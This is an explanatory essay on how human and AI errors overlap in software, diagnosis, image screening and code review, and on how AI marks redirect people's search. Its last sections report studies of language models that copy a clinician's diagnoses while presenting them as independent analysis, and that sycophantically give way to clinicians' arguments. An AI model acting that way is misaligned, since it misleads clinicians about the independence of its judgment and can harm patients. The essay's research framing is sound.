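Engineers faced this problem decades before language models. In multiversion (or N-version) programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. If each version fails once in a thousand runs and the failures are independent, two given versions fail together once in a million. The Airbus A310 controlled its slats and flaps with two separately written programs, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much.

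In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities, in Virginia and California, each wrote a program to the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After passing 200 acceptance tests, every program ran on the same million randomly generated inputs, and the researchers compared its output with that of a heavily tested reference program.

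Six of the programs never failed, and the others each succeeded on more than 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened on about 127 tests, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

Separating the programmers geographically did not help much. One program from Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from California 936 times. By chance they would have failed together about twice, but they did so 325 times. About half of the 45 faults the researchers found involved more than one program. Several programmers, for instance, overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification caused the shared faults, since they had already corrected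 it after an earlier experiment. They suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others, and the programmers gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts had caused the most trouble.

AI systems also show this pattern among themselves. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to five AI coding agents running 23 models and asked for programs in three languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the acceptance tests and were then run on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. In 210 pairs, both programs failed at least once, and 121 of those pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. Most of these matching pairs came from two different agents. Many of the programs computed the circle that passes through three points,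 when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

The students and the agents both had trouble with geometry, so people and AI may also fail together on this task. The evidence is weak because neither experiment ran the two sets of programs side by side.

A second version can still be useful when failures are correlated. When Ron and colleagues took the majority answer of every possible group of three programs, average failures per million inputs fell from 387 to 131. The improvement is less impressive than it looks, because one very poor program accounted for more than half of all the individual failures, and two sound programs can easily outvote a poor one. On the other hand, pooling lists is more forgiving than voting, because only one contributor has to find an item.

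### An audit of shared errors

In *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) propose a paired-error audit to measure how often a hospital's physicians and a language model err on the same cases. Clinicians record their diagnosis and plan before they see the model's, a fixed version of the model works from the same information, and evaluators score both against a reference standard chosen in advance. Each case has one of four outcomes: both are right, only the clinician is wrong, only the model is wrong, or both are wrong. Their hypothetical example covers 1,000 cases.

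| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 84.5% | 6.0% |
| Clinician wrong | 8.0% | 1.5% |

Only the clinicians are wrong in 8.0% of cases, only the model in 6.0%, and both in 1.5%, so their total error rates are 9.5% and 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 9.5% × 7.5% = 0.71% of cases. The observed 1.5% is 2.1 times that rate, and the difference of about 0.8 percentage points is the covariance of their errors.

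A thousand cases contain only 15 shared errors, so the estimated rate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.9% to 2.5%. Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital might reject a model if the rate of shared errors exceeds 1.2 times that expected under independence, which puts the threshold here at 0.86%. If the interval includes the threshold, the hospital has to check more cases or restrict where it uses the model. The model passes only if the whole interval is below the threshold. At these error rates, a pair with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. The pass rate is so low in the smaller audit because passing requires two or fewer shared errors, and chance alone would produce about seven.

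Measuring rare harms also takes large samples. If about 1% of cases involve a serious harm, an audit of 1,000 cases would be expected to include only ten, enough to notice a problem but not to measure it precisely. Amoei and colleagues know of no hospital that has published the four cells for its own cases with clinicians working unaided.

A threshold based on independence is also strict. If the same patients tend to be difficult for both the clinicians and the model, their errors will coincide more often than the product of their average error rates predicts, and a valuable model may fail the test. The model in the example is right on 80 of the 95 cases that the clinicians get wrong. A different model that erred independently on 30% of cases would meet the threshold but share errors with the clinicians on 2.9% of cases, nearly twice as many. Amoei and colleagues guard against passing such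 a model by separately requiring it to be accurate enough. For a hospital choosing between models, the share of cases that both get wrong is more informative than the ratio of that share to the rate expected under independence.

### Physicians and models on 2,133 written cases

The largest measurement of human–AI overlap in diagnosis comes from the study of more than 40,000 diagnoses described earlier, published as *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (2025). Zöller, Berger and colleagues compared physicians on an online platform with five language models on 2,133 cases. Each model listed its five most probable diagnoses. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now very old.

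Individual physicians failed to list the correct diagnosis in 49% of cases, and the models failed in 34% to 54%. Physicians listed the diagnosis in 30% to 38% of the cases a model missed, most often in first place, and models listed it in 31% to 51% of the cases a physician missed. These percentages can be used to calculate how often one physician and one model would both miss the diagnosis.

| | Model with fewest misses | Model with most misses |
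|---|---|---|
| Model misses the diagnosis | 34% | 54% |
| Physician misses the diagnosis | 49% | 49% |
| Both miss it, if independent | 17% | 26% |
| Both miss it, observed | about 24% | about 34% |
| At least one lists it | about 76% | about 66% |

The covariance is positive in both columns, at roughly seven percentage points, so physicians and models tended to miss the same cases. But their misses were far from identical. With the better model, at least one of the two had the diagnosis in 76% of cases, compared with 66% for that model alone and 51% for a physician alone. If their misses had been independent, that figure would have been 83%.

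Zöller and colleagues also combined the lists into a single ranked answer, giving more weight to higher-ranked diagnoses and to more accurate sources. They plotted the accuracy of these mixed groups without giving exact numbers, but the plots show that one physician plus one model did better than either alone, and that adding the best model to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician. Even the weakest model, which was less accurate than the average physician, usually improved the result slightly. For one physician and the best model, the combined answer could include the correct diagnosis at most 76% of the time, because combining lists cannot supply a diagnosis that neither contains.

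When a physician and a model both ranked a wrong diagnosis first, it was seldom the same one, whereas two models often agreed on a wrong answer. Differing errors improve a combined ranking because each wrong answer gets few votes and the correct one rises to the top. But they don't increase the number of cases in which at least one list includes the correct diagnosis. If a physician suspects asthma and the model suggests pneumonia, but the patient has a blood clot in the lung, both lists still lack the diagnosis.

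The overlap was greater for groups of physicians. The combined answers of five physicians lacked the correct diagnosis in 22% of cases, and the models supplied it in 17% to 32% of those. The five physicians and the best model all missed the diagnosis in about 15% of all cases, twice the 7.5% expected if the group's misses and the model's were independent.

The study probably exaggerates the benefit of pooling. Physicians could submit as few as one diagnosis, while the models always gave five, so physicians may have missed some diagnoses because their lists were shorter. The platform's editors also chose the cases partly for their educational value. Zöller and colleagues treat the improvement as an upper bound on what clinics should expect.

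### Reviewers who look for different things

A study of code repositories found much lower overlap. Developers who use AI coding agents often add instruction files, which tell the agent which commands to run and which conventions to follow. Changing one of these files can alter the agent's behavior throughout a project, and no automatic test can establish whether a written rule is true or necessary. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) examined reviews of 2,870 proposed changes that touched such files. They sorted the reviewers' comments by the concern raised, without seeing who had written each one.

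| Concern | Share of human comments | Share of AI comments |
|---|---|---|
| Something the agent needs is missing | 24.6% | 5.4% |
| A stated fact is wrong | 7.8% | 2.5% |
| The content is obvious or useless | 5.6% | 0.4% |
| The rule or file should not exist | 3.9% | 0.2% |
| Security | 1.6% | 1.8% |
| A command, path or link does not work | 5.1% | 8.2% |
| The text conflicts with another rule or file | 4.5% | 11.6% |
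| Spelling, formatting or layout | 2.8% | 19.0% |

People mostly raised points that require knowledge of the project, while the AI reviewers concentrated on things they could check against the text or the repository. Comments made in ordinary use don't show what the AI could have found, because it may not have been asked for a thorough review. Yang and colleagues therefore ran three AI reviewers, each with access to the full repository, on 446 of the changes. People had raised 1,912 concerns about these changes that the researchers had checked and judged valid. OpenCode, running a DeepSeek model, found 3.9% of these concerns, Claude Code 3.2% and OpenAI's Codex 1.3%.

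These figures depend on a strict matching rule. To count a concern as recovered, two human judges had to quote an unbroken passage from the AI's review that raised the same concern in the same direction, though the wording and proposed fix could differ. An AI that called the testing section thin might get no credit for a person's complaint that a particular test command was missing. The rule makes sense for testing whether the AI would have alerted the developer to that specific problem, and its strictness can't account for most of the gap. Even if a looser rule tripled the highest score, the AI would still have missed 88% of the concerns.

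The choice of answer key matters more, because it contained only concerns that people had raised. An AI that found a real problem nobody had mentioned got no credit, so the study shows how little of the human list the AI reviewers reproduced, but not how many correct items the two lists would contain together. A second human reviewer would probably have missed many of the concerns too, particularly the 648 about missing content, because a file could include countless things. Without a comparison between human reviewers, it is hard to tell how much of the difference is specific to people and AI rather than typical of any two reviewers.

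The AI reviewers barely agreed with one another either, and only three concerns appeared in all three sets of reviews. Together they recovered 6.9% of the concerns. Low effort contributed to these results, since about a third of Codex's reviews were one-sentence dismissals that didn't engage with the instructions.

AI reviewers reproduce far more of what people find in ordinary code than in instruction files. Yang and colleagues cite one benchmark in which individual tools recovered 20% to 32% of human review comments and four tools together recovered 41.5%. On another benchmark, the strongest tool scored between 73% and 77%. The low overlap on instruction files is therefore specific to that task, and an organisation can't assume the same overlap in its own work. The omissions were not trivial, however. Where the outcome was known, developers acted on 71% of the concerns that all three AI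 reviewers missed, compared with 55% of those that at least one caught.

### Cases that are hard for both

People and AI have less room to look for different things in images, because both examine the same picture. Amoei and colleagues cite 2024 research on screening mammography by Jiang and others, in which lesions that radiologists found difficult to diagnose were also difficult for AI. A faint lesion gives both of them little visible information, however differently they process the image.

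Language models may also share human blind spots because they learn largely from text that people wrote. Amoei and colleagues suggest that a model trained on medical writing may absorb the mental shortcuts that mislead physicians. They also caution that physicians and models can show the same kind of bias without making the same errors. Both can fixate on a first impression, for example, but the physician may do so because of a recent patient and the model because of the order of facts in its prompt, so the two may go wrong on different cases.

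People may have less to add when the model is better. In Zöller and colleagues' study, the share of cases that physicians alone got right and the model got wrong was about 20% for the model with the most misses and about 10% for the model with the fewest. The share was lower partly because the better model missed fewer cases, but physicians also got a smaller proportion of those misses right (30%, compared with 38% for the worse model). Five old models are too few to establish a trend, but the direction is plausible because a model that gets the easy cases right will mostly miss hard ones.

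## How AI marks and comments redirect a person's own search

The overlap figures so far describe people and AI systems working separately, and they may not hold once a person can see what the AI has marked. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious spots on medical images. Psychologists have simulated it to test how marks change a person's search, choosing where the marks go and how often they are right.

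A mark can make a person miss a finding elsewhere in the image. The mark stands out, so the person looks at it early and starts the search there. They decide whether the marked spot shows what they are looking for, and either answer can make them stop searching too soon. A genuine find can make the search seem complete, while a false alarm can suggest that the image is clear because even the software's best candidate was harmless. The unmarked regions then get less time than they would have had without the mark.

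In 2012, Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe tracked people's eyes as they searched for a letter T among Ls. A red circle sometimes surrounded a letter. When displays had these marks, people looked at less of the display, and when a circle surrounded an L, they were more likely to miss a T elsewhere. But they did not answer sooner, and some displays had several marks. For these reasons, Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024), in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, consider the experiment inconclusive about whether people stopped early.

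### A mark in the wrong place

Moher and colleagues tested 163 people, nearly all recruited online, on displays of twelve letters behind grey noise that imitated breast tissue. A third of the displays contained a T. One group saw no circles. For a second group, each display with a T had a red circle, which surrounded the T in 75% of cases and an L in the other 25%. A third group had the opposite proportions. Both groups that saw circles also saw one around an L in half of the displays without a T. Nobody was told how reliable the circles were.

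| | No marks | Reliable marks | Unreliable marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| T found, all displays with a T | 63% | 78% | 67% |
| T found when the circle surrounded it | – | 89% | 84% |
| T found when the circle was elsewhere | – | 42% | 62% |
| Time to answer "absent", displays with a circle but no T | 4.4 s (no circle shown) | 3.3 s | 4.5 s |

When a reliable mark was in the wrong place, people found a third fewer targets than people who had no marks. They also gave up about a second sooner when there was nothing to find, an effect the 2012 experiment had not shown. A trial that reported only the first row would make the reliable marks look like a clear success.

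These figures allow an unusually clean estimate of coverage because the researchers chose at random which targets to mark, so the marks were no more likely to miss a difficult T than an easy one. The reliable marks and an unaided person would together have found 75% + (25% × 63%), or about 91% of the targets. People using the marks found 78%, which is about 86% of that combined total. Of the 13-point gap, about 8 points come from targets inside a circle that people failed to report, and the other 5 from targets outside the circle that people without marks would have found. Merging the two sets of findings mechanically would have avoided both losses, but it would also have reported a target in at least half of the empty displays, compared with only about 5% for people using the marks.

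Stopping early was partly sensible given the odds. In 300 displays with reliable marks, 125 have a circle around an L, and 25 of those have a T somewhere else. A person who sees that the circle is wrong has a 20% chance of finding a T by searching further. With unreliable marks, the chance is 75 in 175, or 43%. (The paper's figures of 12.5% and 37.5% are shares of all displays with a circle.) Participants' own estimates were 23% and 37%, so they had learned roughly how likely the rest of the display was to contain a T.

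The group with reliable marks was also quicker in general, spending 3.5 seconds even on displays with no circle, compared with 4.4 for the others. This counts against the union assumption, because it suggests that a more reliable AI leads people to search less for what it misses. The group with unreliable marks still found almost everything it would have found without them.

### Rare cancers

Targets are much rarer in cancer screening, where fewer than 1% of UK mammograms show a cancer. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even without software. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017), in *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, pasted an image of a cancer into real mammograms and asked 24 people to look for it. The participants missed 0.7% of the cancers when half the images had one and 10.2% when only 2% did.

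Another 24 people did the task with red boxes as marks. In the version with rare cancers, each person went through 5,000 images over five sessions. A hundred of the images contained a cancer. Of these, 60 had a box around the cancer, 20 had a box in the wrong place and 20 had no box.

| Cancers in 2% of images | Share missed |
|---|---|
| Box around the cancer | 5.6% |
| Box elsewhere | 14.8% |
| No box on the image | 25.8% |
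| Other participants, who never saw boxes | 10.2% |

Weighting the first three rows by how often each occurred gives an overall miss rate of about 11.5%, no better than the 10.2% without boxes. The losses where the software was wrong offset the gains where it was right. The comparison is rough, since the two groups were small and the people without boxes saw only 1,000 images with rare cancers.

Participants missed the most cancers on images without a box to draw their eye, probably because they took a missing box as a sign that the image was less likely to contain a cancer. They knew that the software would probably mark any cancer, and only one unmarked image in about 188 contained one, compared with one in 50 images overall. It is hard to keep searching each image properly after seeing hundreds of unmarked ones with no cancer.

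The order reversed when people had to look for a range of masses, some cancerous and some benign. When targets were rare, they missed 24.4% of cancers if the box was elsewhere, 16.3% if there was no box and 3.0% if the box was right. Participants who worked without marks had missed 20.0%. When half the images contained a mass, participants without marks missed 8.5% of cancers, while those with boxes missed 24.8% when the box was in the wrong place. These groups are hard to compare because the people with boxes reported far more masses that were not there. But in a further experiment with far fewer false alarms, people still missed 17.7% of cancers when the box was elsewhere.

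Marks also affected how people judged the masses they did find. Kunar and colleagues report that people were more likely to misidentify a mass if it lay outside the box. A misplaced box can therefore lead a person to miss a cancer entirely, or to see it and judge it harmless.

### Messages and warnings

A text message might do less damage than a box, which covers part of the image and is hard to overlook. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, replaced the box with a short message beside the mammogram, such as "Cancer Present", that gave no location. The 152 participants, none of them medical experts, searched images of which 10% contained a cancer, and the message flagged two thirds of those. On average, people still missed more of the cancers that the software had not flagged. The gap was widest when every image carried a message, so that an unflagged cancer came with the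 words "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely". The pattern reversed in one of the four versions, which showed only "Cancer Likely" and only on suspicious images, and the researchers could not explain why.

Most of the gap reflected how willing people were to say that a cancer was present, and much less how well they could tell images with a cancer from images without one. That looks like a change in how people decided rather than in what they noticed, but the two are hard to separate here, because a person who stops searching early and answers "absent" by default will also report fewer cancers and raise fewer false alarms.

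A gap between flagged and unflagged cancers can appear without the software doing any harm, if a message helps people find flagged cancers and leaves the rest of their search unchanged. Psychologists who study CAD call this gap an over-reliance effect, but showing a loss requires a comparison group that never has the software. Moher and colleagues had such a group. The 2017 mammogram experiments did too, although its members came from a separate experiment. The text-message experiments had no such group.

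Kunar and Watson (2023) ran the main experiments on warnings, reported in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*. They told some participants that computer-aided detection (CAD) marks could cause them to miss a cancer and told others that the marks were very helpful. The difference in wording had no effect. In a second experiment, they told some participants, "Please IGNORE the CAD cues and DO NOT use them". When half the images contained a cancer, people given this warning missed fewer of the cancers outside the CAD box than people told to use the marks, though the statistical evidence was weak. When only 10% of images contained a cancer, the warning reduced false alarms but not misses. The gap in performance between correct and incorrect marks never disappeared. Participants in the second experiment had ten seconds to answer and took under two on average,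 so they were not short of time.

A hospital that has paid for AI marks would gain little from telling people to ignore them. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* examines another approach researchers have tried, which is to withhold the marks until after a first search.

### From students to radiologists

Most of these participants were students or online volunteers. They learned to recognise a letter or a handful of masses in a few minutes and then answered in seconds, with no patient at risk. A radiologist has years of training, several views of each breast and often earlier scans for comparison. The experiments can show that marks are able to redirect a search, but their miss rates should not be used to estimate those in a clinic.

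There is less evidence from trained readers, and it is mixed. Kunar and Watson cite a 2004 study by Zheng and others in which eight radiologists detected fewer abnormalities in areas the software had not marked, and work by Hupse and others in which experienced readers depended less on the marks. AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (2015) describes a British eye-tracking study of bowel scans in which marks drew radiologists' attention to polyps sooner but also led them to spend longer on the scans. Marks therefore seem to direct professionals' attention, but whether people then stop searching early may depend on the task and on how seriously they take it.

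Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey offered a general explanation in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), a review of research on pilots, plant operators and other users of automated aids. Researchers had treated complacency and automation bias as separate problems. Complacency occurs when people with several tasks monitor an automated system too little. Automation bias occurs when people follow a decision aid into errors of omission, by missing what it fails to flag, or errors of commission, by acting on a false alarm. Parasuraman and Manzey argued that the two overlap and that both arise largely because people pay less attention to information that the automation appears to have dealt with. They found both problems in experts as well as novices, and concluded that instructions do not prevent automation bias. Warnings did not prevent it in the mammogram experiments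 either, though a sufficiently blunt one reduced some errors.

### Finding one thing and missing the next

Satisfaction of search is the tendency to miss a second abnormality after finding a first, although the second would have been easier to detect on its own. It can happen without AI, and radiologists have studied it for more than 50 years, according to Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021) in *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"*. In the experiments with boxes and circles, each image had at most one target, so the harm came from wrong or missing marks. Satisfaction of search suggests that a correct mark can also do harm, because it leads the person straight to a first abnormality and may make them more likely to miss a second.

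The name comes from the original explanation, which was that searchers feel satisfied after finding one thing and stop looking. Many researchers came to doubt that searchers stop early, and *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* calls the idea incorrect. In some studies, radiologists spent just as long on images with an extra, obvious abnormality but still missed more of the others. Two other explanations gained support. The first find may draw attention toward similar things and away from different ones, or keeping it in mind may use up mental resources needed for the rest of the search.

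Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, have since revived the original explanation. They hid faint faces in photographs of dense forest, some easy to find and some hard. Each person saw one version of each scene, with the easy face, the hard face or both, and had an average of 30 seconds per scene. Sixty untrained people and a smaller group of working radiologists both found the hard face less often when the easy one was also there. The people who stopped soonest after their first find showed the largest effect. This pattern is a correlation between people, and the time limit may have encouraged them to move on, so the other two explanations may still account for part of the effect.

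Total reading time can hide this kind of stopping. In an earlier study described by Hollingworth and colleagues, radiologists read chest scans as stacks of slices. When the researchers added an obvious nodule, the radiologists spent 9 seconds longer on the slices that showed it and 12 seconds less on the others, which made up most of the scan. Their total time did not change significantly. A hospital that compared only total reading times with and without AI marks could miss the same shift.

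### Comments on code

Code review is closer to the physician's list of diagnoses, because the reviewer reads text and may report any number of problems. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) ran a controlled experiment with 29 developers with professional experience. They planted 48 defects in small programs, such as a stopwatch and a game of tic-tac-toe. One defect made a program convert numbers to hexadecimal with base 8 instead of base 16.

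The developers produced 72 reviews, 24 in each of three conditions. In the first, they had no help. In the second, they started from a review written by GPT-4 and could delete, reword or add comments. In the third, they started from a review that listed every planted defect and nothing else, to simulate a future tool that finds everything important. The researchers wrote this review and used ChatGPT to rephrase it, but told the developers that it was AI-generated.

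| Average per review, unless stated | No help | AI review | List of every planted defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the supplied review | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied issues kept | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted defects reported (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Time | 42 min | 56 min | 57 min |

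Reviewers kept an average of 89% of the issues the AI raised, and their final reviews contained about 50% more issues than the unaided ones. The additions were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3, and gave the planted defects an average of 2.2 and the other issues the AI raised 1.6. Reviewers with the AI reported more low-severity issues but no more of the serious ones than reviewers without it.

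The AI's reviews contained 42% of the planted defects on average. If reviewers had then searched as well as unaided ones, and if their misses were independent of the AI's, the final reviews would have included about 71%. The median final review included 50%. Part of the shortfall may be because reviewers and the AI found many of the same defects. The experiment is also too small to rule out a real gain or loss. Based on the published regression, the AI review could plausibly have done anything from halving to doubling the odds of finding a planted defect.

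Tufano and colleagues conclude that reviewers concentrated on the places the AI had pointed to. They infer this from the lines people commented on, which is weaker evidence than a record of what they read. Everyone who reviewed the same program in the second condition started from the same AI review and kept most of it, so their comments would have fallen on the same lines even if each of them had read the whole program carefully. A second sign is that they added only about 4.7 issues of their own, compared with the 7.7 that unaided reviewers reported, but some drop was inevitable because the AI had already listed some of the issues they would have found.

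In the third condition, reviewers kept nearly every correct comment they received. So when a final review in the second condition left out a planted defect, it was probably because neither the AI nor the reviewer had raised it, rather than because the reviewer had rejected it. The third condition doesn't show whether reviewers would have caught wrong comments, since the list contained none.

It also gives some evidence against the idea that a good list makes people stop searching. These reviewers reported about 5.6 issues beyond the four planted defects. Unaided reviewers reported about the same number of other issues, since roughly two of their 7.7 reported issues would have been planted defects. Both groups given a review also took longer on average than the unaided group, though the difference was not statistically significant. Tufano and colleagues attribute the extra time to reading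 and checking the comments. If the AI's comments did narrow the search, they did so by occupying reviewers' attention rather than by leading them to stop early.

Other people's comments and the order of files can redirect a review in a similar way. Tufano and colleagues describe an experiment by Spadini and others in which existing review comments helped people find particular kinds of bugs they would otherwise have overlooked. In another experiment, by Fregnan and others, people found more of the bugs in whichever files they saw first.

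GPT-4 is now a very old model for reviewing code. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on 1,000 changes to open-source projects, each containing a bug that people had later confirmed. The best agent, running Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in its top five comments in 71.9% of cases, compared with 47.7% for a model five months older. Agents did considerably worse on a company's private code, where finding a bug more often required knowledge of the project. A developer who starts from such a review is somewhere between the second and third conditions of the 2024 experiment. The developer has fewer bugs left to find, but will also look less hard for them if developers respond to reliability as the people searching for a T did.

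### Labels on AI-written code

Labeling code with its author has a different effect. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. Some passages were labeled with the name of an invented AI tool and the prompt that had supposedly produced them. People had written all the code, and each passage was labeled for some participants but not others, so any difference in reading came from the label.

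Participants looked at the labeled passages for longer. The increase was negligible for very short passages, about 5 seconds (33%) for a six-line passage, and about 15 seconds (60%) for a 25-line passage. The length of the eye's jumps between resting points did not change. Short jumps indicate line-by-line reading and long ones skimming, so by this measure people read the labeled code as closely as the rest, but for longer. Many said in interviews that they had been more thorough with it.

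This is consistent with the experiments with marks, because a label gives different information from a mark. A red box or a review comment singles out a possible fault, which the person can confirm or rule out by checking that spot. The label in this study only identified a whole passage as written by an AI, which gave a distrustful reader a reason to examine all of it. Twelve of the 32 participants said they had applied different criteria to labeled code. Those who trusted AI more tended to look for poor style, while those who trusted it less tended to look for logic errors.

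Fourteen participants also used the prompt in their review, some by going back and forth between it and the code to check whether the AI had done what was asked. A label without a prompt might therefore add less time. Khojah and colleagues put faults in the files to make the task realistic, but they did not measure whether anyone found them. They cite earlier work in which people who spent more time on faulty code found more bugs, so looking longer may help reviewers find faults. They also cite an experiment by Bertram and others in which reviewers who believed a machine had written a patch shifted their gaze from the code to its tests.

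## How a person's input changes what the AI reports

The experiments with marks and comments fixed the AI's output in advance and measured how people responded to it. A chatbot's output also depends on what the person types, so its list can be missing items before the person reads it. The person may give an opinion, which the model then repeats instead of reporting its own findings, or may leave out facts that the model needed.

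### Repeating the clinician's list

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured what happens when a clinician supplies an opinion. They gave 61 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine* to eight language models at 21 settings, which differed in how much the model reasoned before answering. Each setting answered each case 20 times in each of three conditions:

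- the case alone
- the case with an expert's diagnoses and next steps, taken from the published discussion and always including the correct diagnosis
- the case with a misleading version, which omitted the correct diagnosis and recommended steps that an inexperienced clinician might take

Whenever the model received a clinician's list, its instructions were to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the clinician. It then listed three to seven diagnoses.

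When the model saw only the case, 65.8% of runs shared at least three diagnoses with the expert, compared with 93.5% after it had seen the expert's list. For next steps, the figure rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. Lopez and colleagues call this content steering, meaning the model includes more of the clinician's content than it would have produced alone and presents it as its own analysis.

On average, the correct diagnosis appeared 20.4 percentage points more often after the expert list and 5.4 points less often after the misleading one, but the effects differed greatly between models.

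| Runs that listed the correct diagnosis | Case alone | With misleading list | With expert list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 26.8% | 91.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.5% | 27.3% | 87.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no extended reasoning | 70.5% | 67.3% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 75.5% | 65.1% | 95.8% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 82.5% | 80.8% | 96.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning | 78.9% | 79.1% | 88.1% |

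The misleading list left out the correct diagnosis but included no argument against it, and GPT-4o then listed that diagnosis less than half as often. One possible reason is that the model could list at most seven items, so each one it copied left less room for its own.

The gain from expert lists partly reflects copying. The correct diagnosis was on the expert's list, so a model that copied items at random would also have included it more often. Lopez and colleagues could not separate copying from better reasoning, but their figures suggest substantial copying. After seeing the expert's list, the non-reasoning version of Qwen3 included the expert's items 48.5 points more often overall and the correct diagnosis 44.2 points more often. For Gemini 3 Pro at low reasoning, the increases were 10.6 and 10.1 points. A model that chose the best items should have gained more on the correct diagnosis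 than on the others, although it had less room to improve if it already listed that diagnosis often.

The correct diagnosis was already on the expert's list, so the team would not have noticed more even if seeing that list had made the model reason better. The model can still help an expert decide by ranking the right diagnosis first, which it did more often at all 21 settings. *Human AI Collaboration Lifts Diagnostic Decisions*, a trade-press article, describes 2025 research by Lam and others in which pooled input from clinicians also improved models' rankings. The loss after a misleading list is more serious for coverage, because the clinician has missed the diagnosis and only the model could supply it.

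Lopez and colleagues also gave GPT-4o lists of diagnoses that physicians had written for six cases in an earlier trial. In one case, GPT-4o alone listed the correct diagnosis in 90.0% of runs, but it did so in only 2.2% after seeing physicians' lists that lacked it. In a second case the figure fell from 100% to 77.5%, and in three others it stayed at 100%. All the lists for the sixth case included the correct diagnosis. GPT-4o is now a very old model, and its performance fell more than any other model's in the main experiment, but these results show that ordinary physicians' omissions can be enough to make a model leave out a correct diagnosis. Without a transcript, a researcher could easily assume that the model had suggested the diagnosis and the physician had rejected it.

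### Agreement that looks like confirmation

The physicians' lists came from a randomized trial of 70 clinicians, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026). In one arm, a customized GPT-4 gave its opinion first. In the other, clinicians wrote down three diagnoses and three next steps, then pasted them into the system with the case. The AI's instructions were to complete an independent analysis before considering the clinician's answers.

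The researcher running the sessions noticed signs in the transcripts that the AI was not answering independently. Everett and colleagues then sampled 29 encounters from each arm and compared the AI's lists with what clinicians had written unaided. The AI's list contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of encounters (about 14) when it answered second, compared with 3% (about one) when it answered first. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. The researchers planned this analysis only after seeing the transcripts, and the sample covers just two cases, but the gap in diagnoses is large. Instructing the AI to answer independently could not remove the clinician's answers from the text it was working from.

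A clinician who sees their own diagnoses in an "independent" analysis will naturally take this as support. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a clinician gives a diagnosis a 50% chance of being right, and that an AI working alone would list it 80% of the time if it is right and 20% of the time if it is wrong. Seeing it on the AI's list should then raise the clinician's estimate to 80%. But if the AI has read the clinician's answer, it might list the diagnosis 95% of the time if it is right and 80% of the time if it is wrong. In that case, seeing it on the list should raise the estimate only to about 54%.

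The physician has no easy way to tell these situations apart. In a survey after the trial, 97% of clinicians in the arm where the AI answered second said its recommendations had made them more confident in their own list of diagnoses. Some of that added confidence was probably justified, since clinicians scored better with the AI in both arms, but some may have come from the AI repeating their own answers.

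### Models that give way

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user regardless of who is right, is closely related to content steering. Lopez and colleagues distinguish the two partly because users can see when a model is agreeing with them, whereas copied items look like the model's own work.

They tested how models respond to open disagreement, using runs in which the model had already listed the correct diagnosis. After the model chose a diagnosis, a simulated clinician argued for the correct one if the model was wrong, or for a plausible wrong one if it was right. GPT-4o switched in 100% of the runs where it had been wrong and 97% of those where it had been right, so its agreement was almost no evidence that the clinician was correct. These were failures to decide correctly among diagnoses the model had already listed.

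With more reasoning, GPT-5 accepted fewer wrong arguments but also fewer correct ones. Without reasoning, it accepted 86% of the correct arguments and 46% of the wrong ones. At its highest setting, it accepted 26% and 6%. More reasoning also reduced the effect of the misleading list, which lowered the score of GPT-5's own lists by 10.4 points without reasoning and by between 1.7 and 4.4 points at the low, medium and high settings. Qwen3 showed a similar improvement, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro did not consistently benefit from more reasoning.

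Changing the prompt also helped. Lopez and colleagues tried stating that the clinician was not confident, telling the model that the user was inexperienced, and doing both. For GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, each change recovered the correct diagnoses that the models had missed because of the misleading list, but did little to move the correct diagnosis back to first place. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the statement of uncertainty raised the share of runs with the correct diagnosis from 67.3% to 73.0%, slightly above the 70.5% the model reached alone. None of the changes reduced the benefit of expert lists.

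The original instructions had already told the models not to mimic the clinician, so giving them a reason to doubt the clinician's list evidently worked better than telling them to be independent. A physician who is confidently wrong will not say they are unsure, but software could add a statement of uncertainty to every case, since it did no harm when the list was right. Physicians could also avoid the problem by asking for the model's list before sharing their opinion, though that list might redirect their own search.

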